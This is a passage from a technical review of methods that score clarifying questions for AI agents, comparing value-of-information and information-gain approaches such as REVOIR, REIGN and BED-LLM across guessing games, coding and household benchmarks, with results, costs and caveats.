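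The same certainties also worked as a training signal. Suri and colleagues multiplied the reward for a tool call by the agent's certainty, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty. With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.5% to 65.2% on a test of whether to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. A 7-billion-parameter model reached only 45.1% with the ordinary reward. These are the best of three training runs.

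### How REVOIR estimates value

An agent that answers questions in free text has no table of rewards, so REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has a language model estimate them. At each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights of its five interpretations.
2. It writes the answer it would give now. The model rates this answer against each interpretation, and the weighted average of the ratings is the value of acting.
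3. It writes five questions. For each question and each interpretation, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, writes a new answer and rates it as in step 2. The average, minus a cost for long messages, is the value of asking.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

REIGN differs only in the reward. It replaces the rating of the answer with a measure of how concentrated the weights are.

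The proof that information can't hurt assumes that the agent chooses from the same list of actions before and after the user's reply. REVOIR instead writes a new answer each time, and the new one may be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and each draft has a 90% chance of scoring within 0.02 of the best possible reward. With one draft, asking is sure to help only if the user's reply is worth more than 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.12. Of the two example questions, only "Calendar or fiscal?" exceeds this threshold; "Move or copy?" falls short. With the best of three drafts, the threshold drops to 0.021, and both questions exceed it. REVOIR writes only one draft for the factual questions, to save computation.

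### REVOIR against its information-gain twin

These are the results on the ambiguous factual questions, graded from 0 to 1, with Llama-3.1-8B when the conversation ends with the agent's first answer:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
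| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Plain reasoning agent (ReAct) | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| Agent shown the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

At the same small budget, REVOIR and REIGN asked the same number of questions, and their scores differed by 0.011. REVOIR reached 0.537 with 1.9 questions at its smallest budget, while REIGN reached 0.536 with 9.1 at its largest, so comparing those two results overstates how many questions REVOIR saves.

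The whole range is narrow too. Only 0.125 separates answering directly from an agent that has seen the right answer and puts it in its own words. On that scale, REVOIR's smallest budget covers about a third of the distance and REIGN's a quarter. REIGN's correctness also moves up and down by more than 0.01 between neighbouring budgets, so a single gap of 0.011 means little. The better evidence is that REVOIR was ahead at all seven budgets, by 0.015 on average, and always with fewer questions. (All the runs used the same 380 test cases, so these aren't seven independent confirmations.)

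REIGN and an agent that asks questions until its entropy is low enough were about as accurate as REVOIR when all three used GPT-5.4-mini, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. So REVOIR's advantage seems to come mostly from stopping at the right time, and less from picking better questions.

With some reasoning allowed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the interactive methods. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. A clarifying question adds nothing when the answer already covers every interpretation, and the grading didn't penalise length. Agents can't always hedge this way. The archive agent could copy both quarters' reports with little harm, but it couldn't safely move both.

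### Stronger results on household tasks

In the meal-preparation test, REVOIR values a question by writing a whole plan, having the model predict the final state of the kitchen, and estimating the share of the user's hidden preferences that this state would satisfy. These are the results with Llama-3.1-70B for users whose preferences didn't appear among the examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
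|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 28.6% | 0 |
| Plain reasoning agent (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole preference sets, no examples | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 55.8% | 1.9 |
| Agent that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The gains here are much larger than on the factual questions. Two questions did as much as 22, even though REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other agents could ask along the way. But with whole preference sets and no examples, REVOIR only matched the plain agent, so its lead depends on splitting up the preferences or having examples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't run REIGN on this test, and an information-gain agent with the same beliefs might have done just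 as well. The household results therefore support the system as a whole, but they don't show that choosing questions by value is better than choosing them by information gain.

### Corrections as a source of information

An agent can also learn what the user meant by acting, if the user can object to the result. Suppose a worker who sees the wrong quarter's files in the archive says so, and the agent then redoes the job. Suppose also that this correction reduces the value to the worker by 0.1, while answering a question reduces it by 0.05. Asking about the quarter first is worth 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91. Acting at once is worth 0.67 from the workers who meant the calendar quarter, plus 0.3 × (0.97 − 0.1) = 0.26 from those who meant the fiscal one, for a total of 0.93. Acting first is slightly better because only three workers in ten have to say anything. But if half of the workers who meant the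 fiscal quarter never notice the mistake, acting first is worth only 0.80.

REVOIR includes the possibility of a correction in the value of acting. It simulates a correction for each interpretation and estimates the chance of needing one as 1 minus the largest weight. For the archive request, that estimate would be 0.6, although only 30% of workers would get the wrong quarter. The estimate doesn't account for how bad a mistake is, and therefore for whether the user would bother to object.

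When users could correct answers, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B asked about half as many questions as when they could not. It also needed fewer exchanges (questions plus corrections) at every word budget except the smallest, where the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN kept asking questions, and its best correctness was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.577 against 0.569), but it took 6.9 exchanges instead of 3.6.

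### Stakes and stopping

A method that scores questions by value needs no separate stopping rule, because it stops when no question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per question, to account for the worker's effort in answering. "Calendar or fiscal?" has a value of 0.29, so the agent asks it. If the worker says "calendar", the value of "Move or copy?" is then about 0.04, so the agent acts, with 0.99 bits of uncertainty left. An agent that waits for low entropy would ask a second question, even though the answer would not justify the worker's effort.

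Stakes affect a question's value in the same way. If archiving the wrong quarter did real damage and scored, say, −1 instead of 0, the question about the quarter would be worth 0.59 instead of 0.29, but its information gain would still be 0.88 bits.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this by mixing two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals is worth 1, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases is worth 10. Their agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each possible question, asks the question with the highest result, and stops when no result is above zero. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 8.5 to 4.2 questions per animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 per medical case.

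In one published pair of conversations, a rule that stops at 90% confidence ended the diagnosis after nine questions with the wrong disease. The value-based agent continued to the thirteenth question and got it right. When the task was to guess an animal, the value-based agent guessed correctly after eight questions, while the confidence rule continued to the seventeenth.

Dong and colleagues also compared their agent, at each cost, with the best of several alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, or stopping at a confidence threshold. The score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis:

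| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

This comparison favors the alternatives, because they could be retuned for each penalty for asking and the value-based agent couldn't. Still, at the highest penalty the agent would have done better to ask nothing, and this method should avoid that mistake.

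A likely reason is that the agent overestimates what questions are worth. In the animal conversation, the model is 5% confident in its guess after one answer, and the agent values the next question at 0.26. Under Bayes' rule, a question with three possible answers (yes, no and maybe) can at most triple the probability of the best guess on average, so this one should be worth no more than 0.10. The confidence figure may come from a different prompt than the agent's beliefs. But the agent updates its beliefs by querying the model again after each simulated answer, and those beliefs need not be consistent.

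None of the alternatives maximises information gain. The experiment therefore supports the stopping rule, and leaves open whether value also picks better questions.

### Answers the agent doesn't use

The formula for value assumes that the agent makes the best use of each answer, but real agents may not. Huang and colleagues describe two agents that must predict a coin toss and would both guess tails. When told the result, one follows it and is always right, while the other ignores it and is right half the time. The answer carries one bit for both agents, but its value is 0.5 for the first and zero for the second.

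Because less uncertainty does not always give a better result, some researchers measure a question's value by experiment. During training, they copy a conversation, have the agent ask a question in one copy and continue as it normally would in the other, and compare the final results for the same simulated user. They train a small model to predict the difference and use its predictions to steer training towards questions likely to improve the result. They repeat the measurements as the agent improves, because training changes how well it uses answers and how well it performs without them.

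Huang and colleagues then replaced the predicted value with an estimate of information gain and kept the rest of the training procedure. Compared with no guidance, information gain helped in four of six settings and hurt in two, lowering success by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 on telecom tasks. The predicted value did better than both in all six settings. Results on those two benchmarks vary by about 2 points between training runs, so the losses may be partly chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. Of the comparisons here, this one and the one between REVOIR and REIGN come closest to changing only the score.

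### The case for information gain

An agent that maximises information gain needs no reward model, only its weights and its answer model, which a value-based agent needs as well. REVOIR also needs ratings of the answers under each interpretation, and these come from the same language model that proposed the interpretations and wrote the answers. An error of 0.05 in those ratings can be enough to cancel out the whole estimated benefit of asking "Move or copy?" or to produce an apparent benefit where there is none.

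Information gain also does better than a value-based choice on long searches when the agent looks only one question ahead. Suppose 20 animals are equally likely, and a right guess scores 1 and a wrong guess 0. A question that splits the animals 10–10 and the question "Is it a pangolin?" both raise the chance of a right guess from 1 in 20 to 2 in 20. Both are therefore worth 0.05, although the first gains 1 bit and the second 0.29. If each question deducts 0.06 from the score, a value-based agent would guess immediately and be right 5% of the time. Five well-chosen questions would deduct 0.30 and always find the animal. Information gain counts progress that improves the score only several questions later, which may be why it works so well in guessing games.

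Sometimes nobody knows yet how the answer to a question will be used. If the agent is getting to know a new user, whether that person prefers files moved or copied may matter for hundreds of later requests, and a score based on today's reports would not count those requests. Lindley's measure was meant for cases like this.

When the agent knows the task, a designer can get much of the benefit of scoring questions by value, without estimating rewards, by leaving minor differences out of the interpretations. If the archive agent's list has only two entries, calendar and fiscal, "Calendar or fiscal?" still scores 0.88 bits, while "Move or copy?" scores less than 0.01. Yang and colleagues score questions by the final answers, which removes some minor differences because a detail that doesn't change the answer doesn't count. But moving and copying are different answers, so their score would give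 that difference as much weight as getting the quarter wrong.

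## How much explicit scoring gains over prompting

Scoring questions takes far more computation than telling a model to ask a good one, so it is only worth doing if the results are noticeably better. A scoring agent usually also keeps a list of interpretations, checks the list against the user's answers and writes several candidate questions. Any of these steps could help without the score, so the most useful experiments include agents that do all of them but skip the scoring.

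### Guessing animals in ten questions

Kobalczyk and colleagues used 15 animals and played five games about each with every method. One agent asked the first question the model wrote. Another had the model write five questions and pick the best one itself. The scoring agent also wrote five, but asked the one that split its list of 20 animals most evenly. These are the average scores after ten questions, from 0 (the right animal was missing from the guesses) to 10 (it came first):

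| Model | First question | Model picks from five | Scoring picks from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 |

Scoring did best with all three models, but its lead over the better alternative was only 0.2 with GPT-4o mini and 0.4 with Llama. The paper reports standard errors of about 0.1, which is roughly what you would get if all 1,875 scores were independent. But those scores come from 75 games about 15 animals, with 25 sets of guesses per game, so the real uncertainty is larger and the two small leads could be due to chance.

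With the two GPT models, the advantage took several questions to appear. After two questions, the scoring agent was level with the agent that asked the model's first question. With GPT-4o mini, it then reached a score of 5.5 after six questions, while the other agent needed all ten. (With Llama, scoring was already ahead after two questions, by 1.5 to 0.9.)

### Test cases as questions

The second experiment is closer to a real request. The model gets the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and it can ask four questions before writing the program. In each question, it asks the user either to confirm what the function returns for some input or to give the right output. The model then writes 20 programs and is scored on the share that pass hidden tests. Kobalczyk and colleagues used 48 simple tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and 47 competition-level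 tasks from the APPS benchmark.

| Tasks and model | Before any question | Confirming, unscored → scored | Supplying output, unscored → scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46% | 70.8% → 85.6% | 75.9% → 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 71% | 79.6% → 81.5% | 83.5% → 83.8% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 62.4% → 71.3% | 69.7% → 77.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | 36% | 62.9% → 75.3% | 75.1% → 87.2% |

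The paper's conclusion that scoring helps more capable models less holds on HumanEval but not on APPS. On HumanEval, the gain shrank from 15 and 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points and almost nothing with GPT-4o mini. On APPS, it grew from 9 and 8 points to 12 and 12. This is probably because GPT-4o mini already got most of the HumanEval tasks right before asking anything, which left little for questions to fix. On APPS it started at 36%, and there it seems to have made better use of good questions than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

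With scoring, the agent also needed fewer questions. On APPS, GPT-4o mini reached 83.0% after two scored requests for an output, compared with 75.1% after four unscored ones. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the agent predicts answers by running programs and the simulated user never makes a mistake.

### What each part of BED-LLM contributes

The largest comparison comes from Choudhury and colleagues, who ran Twenty Questions with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, using six models. They compared their method, BED-LLM, with three simpler agents and with four versions of itself that each change one part. The last column below averages the final success rates over all 18 combinations of model and category:

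| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 30.3% |
| Chain of thought | 62% | 39.5% |
| Most even split | 83% | 55.4% |
| Answer entropy only | 88% | 57.6% |
| Full score (BED-LLM) | 93% | 70.7% |
| Full score, answer-first joint model | 70% | 42.2% |
| Full score, no filtering of the list | 25% | 26.8% |
| Model picks from the candidates itself | 70% | 38.6% |

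In the chain-of-thought version, the model writes down what it has established and what it most needs to learn before asking a question. This improved results by 9 points on average, far less than scoring did.

BED-LLM beat plain prompting in all 18 combinations and more than doubled its success rate in ten of them. The paper gives the average gain as 37.4 points, but the success rates it lists give an average gain of 40.4. The gain was about 50 points for animals, 46 for celebrities and 25 for miscellaneous things. The baselines were reasonably strong. The paper reports that its version of the even split did much better than Kobalczyk and colleagues' results, and that its plain prompting also improved on earlier work.

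With 100 targets, each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the difference between 93% and 88% in the GPT-4o column could be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, and four of them show how the score and the filter affect results in combination.

| | Model chooses the question | Full score chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Filter | 38.6% | 70.7% |

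The filter and the score together add 40 points, but neither does much alone. With the score but no filter, the agent chooses questions that divide a list full of names it should already have ruled out, and it does slightly worse than plain prompting. With the filter but no score, it has a sound list and sensible candidate questions but often picks a poor one. The top-left figure is for plain prompting, where the model writes one question instead of choosing from several, so it isn't perfectly comparable to the others.

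The bottom row gives the fairest estimate of what scoring adds, because both agents use filtered lists and choose from the same kind of candidates. The difference averages 32 points and ranges from 16 to 55. Scoring questions only by how evenly they split the list accounts for 17 of those points. Replacing the yes-or-no predictions with probabilities adds 2 more. Subtracting the answer noise adds the last 13, because it helps the agent avoid questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if it knew what the user meant.

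Part of the gain comes from identifying the target in fewer questions. When games with Qwen2.5-72B ran to 50 questions, BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn, but the gap narrowed as the other methods eventually solved many of the easier targets.

### Smaller gains with film preferences

In the film recommendation test, a model plays a user with a hidden profile and answers five multiple-choice questions. After every answer, the agent recommends ten films, and the simulated user rates each one from 1 to 5 based on the profile. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but Choudhury and colleagues describe prompting as a stronger baseline here than in the guessing games. Choosing questions by answer entropy alone did not improve on prompting.

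That result fits the theory. People's answers about their tastes are much noisier than answers about a known animal, so ignoring the noise does more harm.

The gains may also have been smaller because of how success was measured. A guess at an animal is either right or wrong, but a popular film can get a decent rating even from someone the agent knows little about.

### Better questions don't guarantee better play

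In the version of Battleship that Grand and colleagues studied, the captain looks for four ships on an 8 × 8 grid and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. To score questions, an agent playing the captain has a model write up to ten, turns each into a short program, and runs the programs on a sample of boards consistent with the answers and shot results so far. The agent can also use this sample to calculate which square is most likely to contain a ship, instead of having the model choose where to shoot.

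GPT-5 answered the questions in all the games between models. The targeting score below runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding all the ships and wasting few shots. Each cell shows the result without and then with question scoring, over 54 games:

| Captain | Bits per question | Targeting, model chooses shots | Targeting, calculated shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.24 → 0.47 | 0.367 → 0.393 | 0.685 → 0.741 |
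| GPT-4o | 0.30 → 0.48 | 0.450 → 0.471 | 0.727 → 0.753 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.716 → 0.698 | 0.708 → 0.722 |

At the assumed error rate, a question can provide at most 0.53 bits of information. Scoring nearly doubled the information per question for Llama 4 Scout, a small model, bringing it to 88% of that maximum. It also almost eliminated questions that provide no information, which had made up 18.5% of Llama's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's.

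But when those two models chose their own shots, better questions hardly improved their play. A simple program that asked nothing and always shot at the likeliest square scored 0.614, far above both models and about the same as the human players' 0.615. The weaker models mainly struggled to use the answers. Calculating the shots raised Llama's score by 0.32, while scoring its questions raised it by 0.03.

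The full method also calculates when to ask and when to shoot. With it, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o each won about 82% of simulated matches against people and 67% against GPT-5. The winner is whoever sinks all the ships in fewer shots on the same board, regardless of how many questions they ask. All players could ask up to 15 questions per game. Both agents used nearly all of them, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight. The wins are fair under the game's rules, but asking that many questions would irritate an office worker.

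*Guess Who?* shows a clearer benefit from the questions themselves. In this version, the agent asks eight questions about 100 characters and then gets a single guess:

| Captain's method | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Scored questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Calculated guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Scoring the questions alone gained 15 and 11 points, but these gains aren't conclusive with only 60 games per cell. When the agent also calculated its guess, scoring added 17 and 23 points. As with BED-LLM, good questions help an agent more when it keeps accurate track of the answers.

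### Finding the one missing fact

A separate line of research tests the prompted model without any scoring. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, gave models problems that lack exactly one necessary fact and asked them to pick the right question from a list. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?", where the missing fact is how many eggs she had at the start. The benchmark contains logic puzzles, plans for stacking blocks, and school maths problems written in words or as equations. These are the shares of right questions with a plain prompt:

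| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths as equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% | 97% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% | 98% |

The researchers ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025 on models that are now several generations old. The two reasoning models, in the bottom rows, did better than the other two on logic and planning but still missed at least half of the questions.

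Li and colleagues also measured the share of right questions on only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. This restriction changed the share by about one percentage point at most on logic puzzles, and raised Gemini's share from 47% to 54% on planning problems. So a model could often solve a problem without being able to tell what was missing from it. This supports Kobalczyk and colleagues' guess that models are better at producing solutions than at producing the question that would distinguish between those solutions.

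An ordinary program that searched up to ten steps deep found the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. Explicit calculation therefore beat these models by a wide margin, although it used search rather than a measure of information. It also needs a formal description of the problem's variables and rules, which nobody writes for an office request.

The models also rarely noticed that anything was missing from the planning problems, and a method that ranks questions can't help a model that sees no reason to ask one. In one test, about 42% of the problems were incomplete and the prompt offered "not sure" as an answer, but GPT-4o chose it 0.7% of the time, Gemini 1.4% and Claude 4.6%.

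### Whether stronger models still benefit

GPT-5 is the only reasoning model tested both with and without scoring in these four studies, and it gained almost nothing. Without scoring, its questions in Battleship already provided 0.47 of a possible 0.53 bits. Scoring added 0.03 bits per question, or about 0.2 bits over a game that starts with roughly 30 bits of uncertainty about the board. With scoring, GPT-5 took 23.8 shots per game instead of 22.8, so if anything it played slightly worse. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already do something similar to scoring internally.

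GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so scoring probably adds even less to the best current ones in games like Battleship. But Battleship suits a model that reasons at length because it can work out the effect of a question by counting squares, which it can't do to predict how an office worker will understand the word "archive".

In BED-LLM's results, the gain from explicit scoring shows no simple trend with model strength. The average gain over plain prompting was 40 points for both Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six models, and GPT-4o. The gain over chain of thought was 34 points for Llama and 23 for GPT-4o, the smallest gain among the six models. Chain of thought had already improved GPT-4o's results more than Llama's, so scoring added less to them.

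In the 2026 test with DeepSeek-V3.2 described earlier, as in Battleship, the prompted model's main weakness seemed to be in how it used the answers rather than in how it elicited them.

Better reasoning may therefore reduce the need to score questions, but an agent may still need an explicit list of what the user might mean. Better reasoning also doesn't ensure that an agent asks at all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications when they reasoned more.

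### The price in calls, time and money

Kobalczyk and colleagues count one model call per question for plain prompting and 125 for their scoring agent, before any filtering. Those 125 calls include 20 for the animals, 5 for the candidate questions and 100 for the simulated answers. Programming tasks need 25 calls in total because running the programs replaces the simulated answers.

The difference in time is smaller than the difference in calls, since many of the calls are short and can run side by side. Choudhury and colleagues measured how long all 100 animal games took with Qwen2.5-72B:

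| Method | Time | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 26 min | 45% |
| Chain of thought | 35 min | 51% |
| Model picks from the candidates | 45 min | 61% |
| Full score | 2 h 29 min | 95% |
| Full score, no filtering | 3 h 11 min | 46% |

Scoring took 5.6 times as long as plain prompting and found about twice as many animals. Leaving out the filter saved no time, because the agent asked many more questions per game. Having the model pick from the candidates is a reasonable compromise where speed matters, since it took less than a third as long as scoring and found 16 more animals than plain prompting.

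In Battleship, scoring the questions more than doubled the cost. The 54 games cost $1.20 with Llama 4 Scout alone and $2.50 with scored questions. With GPT-5, the cost rose from $144 to $368 with no improvement in results. Scoring can be worth the money for a weak model. Llama with the full method cost only $1.44, because programs chose the shots, and it scored 0.764, while GPT-4o alone cost $35 and scored 0.450. But the method relies on a program that generates valid boards, and an agent that handles everyday requests has to get its possible interpretations from a language model.

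### From Twenty Questions to real requests

Long guessing games magnify small differences between questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, and one agent gains 0.9 bits per question while another gains 0.6. After one question, they have about 540 and 660 possibilities left, which makes no practical difference. After ten, they have about 2 and 16, so the first agent will often guess right and the second usually won't.

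Most requests need only one or two questions. For the archive request, a prompted model would probably ask "Move or copy?" and "Calendar or fiscal?" in either order, and would then have the same information as an agent that had calculated the scores. Scoring would make a difference if the model's first question were poor, for example about the file format, or if the worker would answer only one question. In the second case, choosing by information gain gives the less valuable of the two questions, as the previous section showed.

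The programming results are better evidence that scoring can help within a few questions. On APPS, GPT-4o mini's success rate was 68.0% after a single scored request for an output, compared with 59.2% after an unscored one. The model can ask about many possible inputs, most of which reveal little, so choosing carefully matters from the first question. A request with dozens of open details, such as planning a trip or designing a form, is probably closer to this case than to the archive request.

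Twenty Questions tests some abilities that every clarifying agent needs. The agent has to remember what the user has ruled out, avoid asking for the same information twice, and notice when a question won't separate the remaining possibilities. The ablations of BED-LLM show that models of the GPT-4o generation did these things badly without help.

Language models or reference programs, not people, answered the scoring agent's questions in all of these experiments. The people who played Battleship answered one another, and their answers weren't always literally true. One captain asked whether a certain ship was vertical, and the partner said yes although it wasn't, to help the captain hit another ship. An agent that assumed literal answers when scoring its questions would have wrongly concluded that the first ship was vertical.
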